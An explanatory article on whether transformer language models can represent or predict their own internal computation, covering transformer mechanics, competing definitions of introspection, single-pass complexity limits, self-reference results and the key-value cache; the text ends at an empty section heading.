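# Whether feedforward transformers can represent and predict their own internal processes

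## How a transformer computes, and what knowing its own processes would mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. Chatbots that run on these models also make statements about themselves, such as that they are unsure of an answer, added two numbers by carrying the one, or would refuse a certain request. These statements may only be imitation, because the text the models learned from is full of people describing their own thoughts. But some may also depend on what is happening inside the network at the time.

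A transformer computes each piece of text in a single run from its first layer to its last, with no loop back. Some researchers conclude from this that such a network cannot observe its own computation. Others have published experiments in which models predict their own answers, or report a change that an experimenter made to their internal state, but critics dispute what those experiments establish. Much of the dispute depends on what "knowing its own processes" should mean for a network, which is hard to discuss without some idea of how the network works.

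### One prompt through the network

The "decoder-only" transformer is the predominant design among today's leading models, according to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A short prompt is enough to show its parts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed them with "Austin".

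A tokenizer first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. This prompt has about ten tokens. For each token, the network looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, in an embedding table. That vector is the starting state of the *residual stream*, the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. One run from the first layer to the last is a *forward pass*.

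Each layer consists of two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It contains a number of attention heads, and each head computes three smaller vectors from the residual stream: a query for the current position i, and a key and a value for every position j up to and including i. The better the query matches a key, the more weight the head puts on that position:

weight of j for i = softmax over j ≤ i of (query_i · key_j / √d)

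Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax is a function that turns a set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies each value by its weight, adds them up, multiplies the sum by one more matrix and writes the result into the stream at i. A head at "is" can therefore fetch information from "Dallas" and "capital". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reports that this block is commonly interpreted as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second writes the content that goes with them.

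If h(l, i) is the state of the residual stream at position i after layer l, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

h(l, i) = h(l−1, i) + A(l, i) + M(l, i)

where A(l, i) is the output of the attention block, which depends on h(l−1, 1) up to h(l−1, i), and M(l, i) is the output of the MLP block, which depends on h(l−1, i) + A(l, i). After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Austin" comes out on top. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states a consequence of this layout as a formal proposition: the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Whatever one part of the network can use about the work of another part has to pass through it.

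Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" partly through an intermediate step, Texas, that never appears in the text. Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that imitates Haiku's MLP blocks with more interpretable units, called features. In it they found a group of Texas features downstream of the Dallas features and upstream of those that promote "Austin". They then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital were largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This account is incomplete, because the model also uses a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. The method gives its developers a satisfying account of only about a quarter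 of the prompts they try.

To continue the text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. "Austin" now enters the first layer like any other token. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so rerunning the earlier positions would produce the same keys and values. The software therefore stores these for every layer in the *key-value cache* and computes only the new position. The cache saves computation without changing the result, and it also keeps intermediate results from earlier passes available to later ones.

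A transformer is feedforward in the sense that the only states h(l, i) takes as input are those one layer down, at the same position or earlier ones. Layer 20 at "is" can therefore use whatever layers 1 to 19 wrote at "is" and at "Dallas", but layer 5 at "is" can use nothing that layer 20 computed at any position. Ferrando and colleagues describe the computation as a directed acyclic graph, a network of dependences in which no path leads back to its start. Text generation as a whole does contain a loop through the text, because the chosen token is the only route from the top of the network back to the bottom. (Many papers also use "feed-forward network" more narrowly, for the MLP block.) How much a fixed stack of layers can compute in one pass is a separate question, on which there are formal results.

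Research on self-knowledge uses a few tools to study these passes. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from a model's activations, the values that the network computes during a pass. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A *steering vector* is a direction in activation space that stands for a concept, often found by subtracting the activations on one kind of text from those on another. Adding it to the residual stream pushes the output towards the concept. *Ablation* removes a component's output, for instance by setting it to zero, to see what depended on it. *Patching* replaces a component's output with its value from a different run; if the answer changes from "Italy" to "France", that component carried something relevant to the country. Ferrando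 and colleagues warn that crude interventions can push the network into states that never arise in ordinary use, and that other components sometimes compensate for one that has been removed.

### Four things a model might know about itself

A model might know four different things about how it processes the Dallas prompt. The first is its output; for example, it might state before answering that it would answer "Austin". The second is what its current activations encode, which here includes a representation of Texas. The third is the steps of the computation, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The fourth is its weights, the fixed numbers from training that make the network connect Dallas with Texas.

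*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts models' self-descriptions in nearly the same way, by whether they concern internal mechanisms, behaviours, uncertainty or weights, but it puts activations and steps under one heading. It is better to separate them, because a representation can be active without contributing to the answer. A model might correctly report that its representation of Texas was active on a prompt where the shortcut alone produced the answer.

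Outputs are in one respect the easiest of the four, because a model can work out what it would say by computing the answer internally and reading the requested property off the result. This self-simulation requires no information about how the model produces the answer, and it covers only single answers. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) distinguishes self-simulation from describing a general disposition that no single pass contains, such as how often a model would answer "yes" across a family of questions.

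A model has almost no direct access to its weights. A forward pass multiplies activations by them, but apart from a few entries, such as the current token's embedding, they never enter the residual stream, so the model can't look them up the way an attention head looks up an earlier token. It can only describe them using what it learned in training or infers from their effects. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites models that, after fine-tuning (further training) on examples of insecure code, could state that the code they write is insecure. They correctly described what their weights do without reading any of them.

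Success with one of these objects does not guarantee success with another. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters to choose products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character had numerical preferences over five attributes; Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care about the noise and price of a washing machine. The training data contained only the choices, not the preferences. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the preferences as numbers. Early in training, the preferences inferred from the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but the model's stated preferences correlated at only 0.25 with the inferred ones. Later in the same training run, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had not trained the model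 to report anything. At the early point, the model could have predicted its next choice well by simply making it, but it would still have misdescribed the rule it was using to choose.

The different kinds of self-report do not seem to share one mechanism. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that two of the abilities tested in Anthropic's models were most sensitive to interference at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. A third ability, recognising words that somebody else had put into the model's answer, was most sensitive at an earlier layer.

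### What counts as introspection

Many philosophers have held that human introspection is immediate and privileged, meaning that people know their own mental states without relying on anything external, and better than others can. Others deny this and hold that people interpret themselves in much the same way as they interpret each other. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) builds on this second view. Under its "lightweight" definition, a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The definition uses "internal" instead of "mental" to avoid implying anything about consciousness.

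Comșa and Shanahan apply their test for introspection to two cases. In the first, a Google Gemini model wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, claiming to have read the poem aloud several times. It had not, and the whole account is most plausibly explained as mimicry of human writers. In the second, a model had to say whether its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, was high or low. The model has no direct access to this setting, but a high temperature produces odd text, and the model can infer the temperature from the text it has written. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal example of introspection because the setting caused the report.

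Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If they conclude that they have a fever, a causal chain leads from their state to their report, but nobody would call that introspection. Song and colleagues therefore require that the process yield information about internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge. They argue that introspection would be worth having because it could replace outside evaluators, which a report can't do if an outsider could have produced it with no more computation. Their experiments indicate that models' reports of their own sampling temperature fail this test. The statement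 "I got to Austin by way of Texas" would also fail, because anyone who reads the prompt can guess it.

The requirement leaves open who the outsider is and what the outsider may do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines the outsider as an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if this observer cannot reliably recover it, while the model can because its internal states encode it. The choice of observer can determine whether a model counts as having privileged access. In experiments with hidden preferences like those of Gregor Samsa, an observer cannot recover the preferences from a single conversation but can by asking the model for thousands of choices, which is how the experimenters measure them.

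Some philosophers require more than an informational advantage for introspection. Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, criticises a related lightweight account, which counts a system as introspecting if it forms representations of its mental states and can use them to guide what it does. She objects that current models lack a persisting subject to have these states, that their reports rest on public text that would equally support a judgement about some other system, and that ordinary self-regulation in any complex system would count as introspection on this account. The objection about public text is close to Song's, but the one about a persisting subject differs because no measurement of how well a model reports its activations could answer it.

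The Dallas prompt can illustrate the four criteria in Lindsey's definition. Suppose that a model, in the middle of that prompt, reports that it is using a representation of Texas.

- *Accuracy* requires that the report be true.
- *Grounding* requires that it causally depend on the state it describes. Had an experimenter swapped in California, the report should have changed to California. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model because training taught it to.
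- *Internality* requires that the causal path not run through the model's own earlier output. With California swapped in, the model writes "Sacramento", and anybody can work back from there to California.
- *Metacognitive representation* requires more than a direct translation of the state into words. An active Texas representation makes the word "Texas" more likely, so a sentence that begins "I am thinking about" may end in "Texas" for that reason alone. The network must have registered something like "a thought about Texas" before or while it produces the report.

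*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has since adopted the four as a checklist for its own experiments. Atkinson and colleagues require faithfulness and grounding, which correspond roughly to the first two. Accuracy without grounding has been observed in practice. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on introspective reports leads to "causal bypass", in which the report is no longer caused by the state it is supposed to describe.

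In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection. The first, privileged access, requires a model's report to depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. The second, second-order computation, requires the report to come from a representation of another of the network's representations. They argue that privileged access is necessary but far from sufficient, because everything a transformer does is a computation over its hidden states. A model also reads out hidden states when it classifies a review as positive, but nobody says it is introspecting on its representation of sentiment.

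They explain what is missing by comparing transformers to computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, for example by adding two variables and printing the sum. A reflective program can also obtain a description of those values, such as that a certain variable exists and holds a number, and act on that description. Transformers always use their hidden states. The second-order condition concerns whether they also represent those states, as a reflective program represents its variables.

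Accurate reports cannot settle this, as Singh and colleagues show with a simple rule. Suppose that tampering with a model's activations usually increases the length of some hidden state vector, and that a rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length passes a threshold. The reports would be reliable. They would depend causally on the internal state, by a path that involves no earlier output, and an observer who saw only the text could not match them. But the rule does not monitor the hidden state as a hidden state. It converts a length into a sentence, much as the metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature, and we don't need to say that the strip represents the temperature.

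This rule also challenges Lindsey's test for metacognitive representation. Lindsey seeks only indirect evidence of such representations, by adding a steering vector and asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought. The correct answer is "yes", which is not the word the vector promotes. Lindsey reasons that the network must have represented the presence of the impulse to turn it into a "yes". But the threshold rule produces a "yes" from an altered state without any such representation, so the inference does not hold as it stands. Lindsey accepts that the mechanisms behind the results could be shallow and narrowly specialised.

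Singh and colleagues do not offer a direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They name some findings that would count as evidence for such a representation. An internal signal for "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the network should use it, for instance to make an answer more cautious. The signal should also be separable from its cue, both when the norm is high without an intervention and when it stays low despite one. They also grant that the view of introspection as self-interpretation, which Comșa and Shanahan start from, is easier to satisfy, so to that extent the disagreement between the two papers is about what "introspection" means. The threshold rule may be good enough for somebody who only wants to detect tampering. But it fails when an unusual prompt raises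 the norm, because the model then reports an intervention that never took place, in the same words as a true report.

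## The argument that a feedforward network cannot observe itself

The choice between definitions of introspection would matter little if the design of the transformer ruled out self-observation under all of them. Some researchers have argued for something close to this. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. During a forward pass, information moves only upwards, through a fixed number of layers.
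2. A computation of fixed depth cannot repeat a step as many times as a problem may require.
3. To observe its own processes, a system must run a model of itself, and the model must also cover the modelling, and so on without a fixed limit.
4. Reading back its own text does not give a transformer the missing repetition, because text carries only words and not the workings of the network.

If all four hold, a transformer cannot observe its own processes.

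Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) come closest to defending the whole argument in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They ask whether an AI system could keep improving itself without human help. The mathematician John von Neumann had observed that a machine below a critical size can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above that size can build machines of equal or greater complexity. Zhang and colleagues conjecture a similar "introspection threshold" for self-improvement. A system crosses it when it can simulate its own operation well enough to find and repair its defects; below it, errors accumulate and progress stalls. They hold that this kind of introspection requires recursion to an arbitrary nesting depth, which a single pass cannot perform. They add that a written chain of thought gives the model a loop, but that this loop runs over tokens, not over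 the computation in the weights. Their conclusion is still weaker than the argument's. They call the feedforward design a candidate bottleneck, and say only that the evidence does not show that current models have crossed the threshold.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, defend a version of the first two premises and draw no conclusion about introspection. Their concern is state tracking, which means keeping a running record of a situation and updating it with each new input:

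s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t))

If the new state s(t) depends on the old state and the new input x(t), a feedforward network must compute it at least one layer above s(t−1). Each update therefore moves the state higher, until no layers remain. Even before then, the layers below the state cannot use it. Mozer and colleagues cite experiments on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, in which the word "bank" was ambiguous in the shallow layers and was resolved to a river bank only in deeper ones. If layer 6 resolves the meaning, layers 1 to 5 process all the later words without it. This could explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash advised a man with a fishing pole against wearing sandals at the river bank, and then said that he would very likely find a cash machine there. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

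Anything a model represents about itself would be subject to the same restriction, since it would first appear at some layer and the layers below could not access it. One of their examples comes close to the question of self-knowledge. When a user asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number between 1 and 100, it answered "lower" to a guess of 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70. No number fits all three answers, so the model's answers were not based on one.

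### A different argument, about consciousness

The feedforward architecture is also the basis for an objection to the claim that language models are conscious. Several theories hold that subjective experience requires recurrent processing, in which signals travel back to earlier stages. Victor Lamme's theory makes this the central requirement, and Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory implies that a purely feedforward system has no consciousness. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) counts this among the strongest objections to consciousness in the language models of the time. He replies that models feed their past outputs back in as input, that some forms of consciousness may not need memory, and that recurrent language models already exist.

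None of this bears directly on whether a network has information about itself. Even if experience requires feedback, a feedforward network could still represent its own uncertainty. Chalmers therefore treats self-models separately from consciousness. He thinks transformers are probably capable of self-models in principle and that whether current models have them is an empirical question, although he judged the self-models of 2023 systems to be poor. Zhang and colleagues likewise restrict their claim to functional introspection. Higher-order theories do connect the two topics, because they hold that a system is conscious only if it represents its own mental states. On those theories, lacking a self-model would count against consciousness, but a lack of consciousness would not show whether a system has a self-model.

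### What a single pass can compute

The second premise, about fixed depth, has a precise counterpart in complexity theory. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that whatever a transformer computes in a single pass lies in a class called uniform TC0.

TC0 is defined using circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. A yes-or-no problem belongs to TC0 if a family of threshold circuits solves it, with one circuit for each input length n, a size that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, and a depth that is the same for every n. Uniform TC0 also requires that one simple procedure can write out the circuit for any n. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, this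 procedure is a Turing machine whose memory grows only with log n. Without this requirement, the circuits could have the right answers built in, even for problems that no algorithm can solve.

The proof translates a transformer into such circuits piece by piece. It assumes that every number inside the network has at most c·log n bits, for some constant c. So few bits can take only about n^c different values, so a circuit of depth 3 can simply list every possible input with its output. Three such lookups cover most of a layer: one computes the attention scores, one multiplies each vector by its weight, and one combines the results, including the MLP block. What remains is adding up n numbers across the positions, once to normalise the weights and once to form the weighted sum. Threshold circuits can do this at some constant depth a. A transformer of L layers therefore becomes a circuit of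 depth

3 + (9 + 2a)·L

where the first 3 is for the embedding. The input length n does not appear in the formula, so the depth is constant and the problem is in TC0. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that the bound survives even if the numbers have polynomially many bits, so it is not an artefact of coarse rounding.

TC0 includes multiplying and dividing very long numbers, and finding the sum or maximum of a whole list. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, report that slightly idealised transformers can solve every problem in uniform TC0 if the input comes with enough blank padding tokens. Computations in which each step depends on the one before, with no shortcut, seem to lie outside TC0. Chiang's example is evaluating formulas such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1). A transformer can check that the brackets match in formulas of any length, but it probably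 cannot work out in a single pass whether any given formula is true. Merrill and colleagues use the example of a shell game, in which five objects change places in a long series of swaps and the model must say where one of them ends up.

Nearly all of these exclusions are only probable, because they depend on unproved assumptions. The two examples above are complete for NC1, the class of problems that circuits can solve if their depth may grow with log n. This means that if TC0 contained either example, it would contain all of NC1.

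| Problem | A single pass cannot solve it in general if |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a Boolean formula is true | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Following swaps among five objects | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Deciding whether a set of "if A and B, then C" rules is consistent | TC0 ≠ P |
| Finding out whether any assignment satisfies a logical formula | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Computing the permanent of a matrix | no assumption needed |

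The last row follows from two results. The permanent is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Allender that it lies outside TC0 under a stricter form of uniformity than the one they used. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey, records that they later tightened their own theorem to this stricter form. Chiang's theorem uses it as well. So no transformer of fixed depth can compute the permanent in one pass for matrices of every size, whatever turns out to be true of the other classes.

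Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) lists the separation as a fundamental open problem. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. The AI-generated results of late 2026 have not changed this. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports a Claude model's machine-checked proof that no polynomial-size arithmetic circuit computes the permanent, but arithmetic circuits are a different model of computation. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, an OpenAI preprint may also contain a superlinear lower bound for general Boolean circuits, where earlier bounds were only linear. That proof is unconfirmed, and even if it holds, the bound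 is only slightly more than linear, while a separation would require a super-polynomial one.

The theorem is also narrower than the second premise may suggest. It concerns exact solutions for inputs of unlimited length, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may solve the excluded problems easily when the input length n is small. A network with modest depth can handle quite long inputs. Mozer and colleagues explain that a network can find out whether a string contains an odd number of 1s by combining neighbouring pairs in the first layer, pairs of pairs in the second, and so on. At one layer per doubling, twenty layers cover about a million symbols. Depth proportional to log n is also enough for the shell game. But training may not find a solution even if one exists. When Merrill and colleagues trained small models on the swaps, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the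 number of swaps grew.

In the same experiment, two other designs, a recurrent network and a hybrid, stayed nearly perfect. The hybrid replaces some attention layers with layers that pass a running state from each position to the next. With padding, such hybrids can solve every problem in NC1, yet information in them still moves only upwards from layer to layer. An architecture can therefore avoid the restriction to TC0 while keeping this one-way flow.

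### From bounded depth to self-representation

Even if a single pass cannot iterate without limit, it may still be able to represent its own states. To represent a state, a network must compute something that depends on the state in the right way, and this may take very little computation. For example, layer 20 can read what layer 15 wrote at the same position. A unit in layer 20 that becomes active whenever the Texas representation exceeds a certain strength is, in circuit terms, a single threshold gate. One can doubt, as Singh and colleagues do, that such a unit represents the Texas representation *as* a representation, but this doubt is about how the rest of the network uses the unit, and more iteration would not remove it.

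A transformer of fixed depth can even simulate another computation, if that computation is shallow enough. Merrill and Sabharwal construct transformers that take a written description of a threshold circuit and an input to it, and compute the circuit's output. Since a transformer's pass is equivalent to such a circuit, one transformer could in principle compute in a single pass what a shallower one would do, if the prompt included a description of the shallower one.

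The one-way flow does limit what a network can observe about itself. No layer can observe what happens above it in the same pass, so the last layer's work goes unobserved until the next token at the earliest. Nor can a higher layer make a lower one rerun with new information. If layer 30 detects that layer 10 picked the wrong meaning of "bank", it can add a correction to the residual stream, but layers 11 to 29 have already used the wrong meaning. A network therefore cannot completely observe a pass from within that pass, but this does not show that it cannot observe itself at all. Any observer that takes time to observe will have some last act that it has not yet observed, and we don't normally conclude from this that it observes nothing.

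### A depth budget

How much of itself a network can describe in one pass depends largely on the number of layers. The figures here are illustrative and not measurements of any model.

Take a network of L = 48 layers and ask it whether its answer to the Dallas prompt would have an even number of letters. It can reply with a single token, so one pass may be enough. Suppose that it needs d = 24 layers to arrive at "Austin" and r = 6 more to get from there to "yes". A single pass suffices only if

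d + r ≤ L

and here 24 + 6 = 30, which leaves room to spare. Now change the question to one with more steps, such as the capital of the state where the author of a certain novel was born, and suppose that the answer is ready only at layer 45. The network can still give the answer. But 45 + 6 = 51, so it cannot say in one pass whether the answer has an even number of letters. It would know the answer without being able to describe it.

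The formula applies when the description has to start from the finished answer, but a report on an intermediate state can start as soon as that state exists. If the representation of Texas is complete at layer 12, a report that takes six layers to compute can be ready at layer 18, no matter how many more layers the network needs to compute the capital.

The same count confirms that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot meet the demand for unlimited recursion. If each further level of description (a description of the description, and so on) takes another r layers, then k levels fit only if d + k·r ≤ L. With the first set of figures, k can be at most (48 − 24)/6 = 4, and a deeper network would allow more. A network that runs out of layers for further levels can still describe its own answer.

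Layers in real networks do several things at once, and training may never produce an arrangement that the number of layers allows. The layer budget still suggests a testable prediction that, as questions require more layers to answer, a model's single-pass descriptions of its answers should become inaccurate before the answers do.

### Limits on every self-predictor

Some limits on self-prediction have nothing to do with layers, and it would be unfair to hold them against transformers in particular. Consider the question "Will your answer to this question be no?", to which the system must reply yes or no. If it replies "yes", it has predicted a "no" that it did not give, so it is wrong. If it replies "no", it has denied giving the very answer it gave, so it is wrong again. Write a = 1 for "yes" and a = 0 for "no". The correct answer is always 1 − a, and a correct reply would require

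a = 1 − a

which neither value satisfies. The proof makes no assumption about architecture, memory or time. A recurrent network, a computer with unlimited memory and a human being all fail in the same way.

But an outsider who knows the system well can correctly write down "it will say no", because the note does not change the reply. The difficulty arises because the system's prediction is also the reply it predicts. It also depends on the negation. If the question is "Will your answer to this question be yes?", both "yes" and "no" are correct, and "How many words does your answer have?" has the correct answer "One".

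This is the simplest case of diagonalisation, a method of proof that constructs an object that disagrees with every candidate on a list. Suppose a program P could correctly predict whether any program will answer yes or no. Then one could write a program D that runs P on D and gives the opposite answer, so P would be wrong about D. Zhang and colleagues use a related result, Rice's theorem, to show that no procedure can decide for every possible modification of a program whether it would be an improvement. They avoid the problem by judging only what a program does within a limited number of steps. These results rule out a predictor that is right about everything, but they are compatible with one that is right about nearly everything anyone would want to ask.

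### Programs that contain their own description

Another general worry is that a complete self-description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on. A finite text certainly cannot contain a full copy of itself as one of its parts, since a part is shorter than the whole. But programs get round this with a device called a *quine*, a program that prints its own code. It works in English too:

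Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with the same two lines they started with. This works by using the same text in two ways, as an instruction to carry out and as data to copy. The description is shorter than the whole, and following the instruction expands it.

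Kleene's second recursion theorem generalises this. For every computable procedure f that turns programs into programs and always finishes, there is a program e that behaves exactly like the program f(e).

- For any program u, let g(u) be the program that runs u on u's own code, and then runs whatever program comes out.
- Let v be a program that, given x, computes f(g(x)).
- Let e = g(v). By the definition of g, e runs v on v's own code. The result is f(g(v)), which is f(e), and e then runs it.

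If f turns x into a program that prints x, then e is a quine. If f turns x into a program that simulates x for at most T steps, then e simulates itself. Zhang and colleagues use this self-simulating program as their formal model of "introspection", a name they take from the mathematician Cutland. They then add a part that evaluates the simulation and a part that rewrites the code accordingly, which gives a program that can improve itself.

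The limit of T steps is essential because f must always finish, and an unlimited simulation might not. This limit is in tension with the third premise. The formal part of the paper treats introspection as self-simulation for a limited number of steps, but when Zhang and colleagues turn to transformers, they say that introspection inherently demands unbounded recursion. Kleene's theorem supports only the limited version. It also does not enable a program to predict its final answer before giving it by simulating itself from the beginning, because each simulated step takes at least one real step. To predict the answer early, the program would need a shortcut, just as a transformer would need spare layers.

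Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that current models lack the structure the theorem describes. They do not claim that any of these reasons follows from the theorem.

The main argument is that no deployed model is known to have access to a description of its own weights, or control over them. The weights are far too large to fit into the prompt. An agent built around a model may rewrite the code that calls the model, but this doesn't change the model. A model might approximate its own weights, but small errors would accumulate with each round of self-revision. Zhang and colleagues compare such a system to one of von Neumann's self-reproducing machines without its blueprint. They also cite the limited depth of a single forward pass, and evidence that models' statements about themselves imitate human text and do not depend on the states they describe.

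The missing blueprint is a serious obstacle to the kind of self-modification the paper studies. The paper proves that a self-contained system must have a generative self-description, like a quine's, if it can make any chosen change to any part of itself. (To make the empty change, the system has to output its whole code unaltered, so it must be able to produce all of it.) But a model that reports an active representation of Texas is not rewriting anything. It needs information about one activation, which is in the residual stream, and not about the billions of weights that produced it. Three of the four things a model might know about itself, namely its output, its activations and the steps between them, do not require a blueprint.

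### How the four premises stand

The premise that information moves only upwards is true of the standard transformer by construction, although some newer designs send information through the same layers repeatedly. The premise about fixed depth has been proved if it means that a single pass can compute only what is in TC0. This rules out tasks like the shell game if TC0 ≠ NC1, which has not been proved. How often a trained model runs short of layers on an ordinary question has to be determined by experiment.

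The third premise, that self-observation requires modelling without limit, is a definition, and a very demanding one. People can think about their own thoughts, and perhaps about that thinking, but hardly to the hundredth level, so they would not qualify either. Under a definition that people can meet, the argument fails, and the only remaining constraint is the depth budget.

The premise about written text is ambiguous. If "the workings of the network" means its weights, then text does not contain them. If it means activations, the premise is incomplete, because each pass can use the key-value cache from earlier passes as well as the words, and the cache holds results from every layer at every earlier position.

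## How later steps in a transformer can read earlier ones

The key-value cache is one of three ways a transformer can use the results of its earlier computation. The others are the residual stream, which carries results from layer to layer within a single position, and the chosen token, which returns to the first layer as new input.

The residual stream and the cache carry results only from lower layers to higher ones. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) states this rule as a definition. At later positions, therefore, only layers k + 1 and above can read what layer k computed at an earlier position. No layer is above the final one, so its result reaches later positions only through the chosen token.

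### Four layers and three positions

Consider a four-layer network that answers "Austin" to the Dallas prompt, which ends with the tokens "Dallas" and "is". Suppose that layer 2 at "Dallas" computes that the city is in Texas, layer 3 at "is" combines Texas with "capital", and layer 4 at "is" gives "Austin" the highest score. The table shows which results layer 3 can use when the network then processes "Austin".

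| | at "Dallas" | at "is" | at "Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | lost | only through the word "Austin" | not yet computed |
| Layer 3 | only through the word "Austin" | only through the word "Austin" | (the reader) |
| Layer 2 | readable | readable | readable |
| Layer 1 | as far as layer 2 passes it on | as far as layer 2 passes it on | as far as layer 2 passes it on |

At "Austin", layer 3 can read the internal state representing Texas at "Dallas", although the word "Texas" appears nowhere in the text, but it cannot read layer 3's output at "is". Layer 4 can, but it is the last layer, so no higher layer can use what it reads. Layer 4's output at "is" affects later steps only through the choice of the next word. Its output at "Dallas" does not affect them at all, because the prompt already supplied the next word, "is".

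A blog post for non-specialists, nostalgebraist's *information flow in transformers*, describes this as a trade-off. The earlier a layer is, the less processed the results it can look up, but the more layers remain to use them. During text generation the restriction seems wasteful, since every layer has finished with "is" before the network starts on "Austin". The restriction exists because of training, when the whole text is available from the start and the hardware can run layer 1 at all positions at once, then layer 2, and so on. If layer 1 at "Austin" needed layer 4's output at "is", training would have to process the text one word at a time.

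Apart from the weights, several things stay unreadable to later positions in the standard design:

- The results of layer k, for layers 1 to k.
- The final layer's output, except for the token that the software picks from it. "Austin" is the same input whether its probability was 0.95 or 0.4.
- Values that a block uses internally and never adds to the stream, such as the attention weights, the queries and the pattern of active units inside the MLP block.
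- The sampling temperature and the random draw that selected the token.

Losing the final layer's output may matter less than it seems. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the state one layer below the top may already strongly favour "Austin". The last layer can read that state at every later position, although it can do very little with it.

### Two opposite mistakes

Generating text one token at a time can make it seem that a model forgets everything except its words at each step. *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent* (Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) comes close to this view. It describes the network's state as a function of the earlier tokens alone, and each token as a partial observation of the state that produced it. In the paper's example, someone computing the Fibonacci sequence writes down only whether each number is greater than 1,000. The next number is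 the sum of the previous two, so these notes are not enough to continue, and the person has to start the calculation again.

The tokens do determine the state, since anyone with the weights can recompute every activation from the text. But the network can look up intermediate results in the cache instead of recomputing them from the text. Gemini 3 Fast failed to keep a number in mind in the number game, but nothing in the architecture prevents a model from doing so. When the model agrees to play, layer 10 could write a representation of 57 into the residual stream, and layers 11 and above could look it up at every later guess, so the number would never have to appear in the text.

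The cache is an incomplete record, and later steps can read only part of it, because each attention head retrieves only what its trained matrices extract. In Merrill and Sabharwal's definition, if a network has 16 heads, each head's value vector at each position is one-sixteenth as long as the residual stream, and the head averages these vectors over positions. If training never produced a head that retrieves a certain kind of state, that state stays in the cache but later steps don't read it.

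The cache also doesn't add depth. In the earlier example, a 48-layer network has its answer ready only at layer 45 and needs six more layers to work out whether the answer has an even number of letters. At later positions, only layers 46 to 48 can read the answer, so the network is three layers short. Waiting for more tokens doesn't help, because each further step must happen at a higher layer than the one before. But if the network writes the answer down, the next pass receives it at the first layer and can use all 48 layers to count the letters.

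### What a written chain of thought adds

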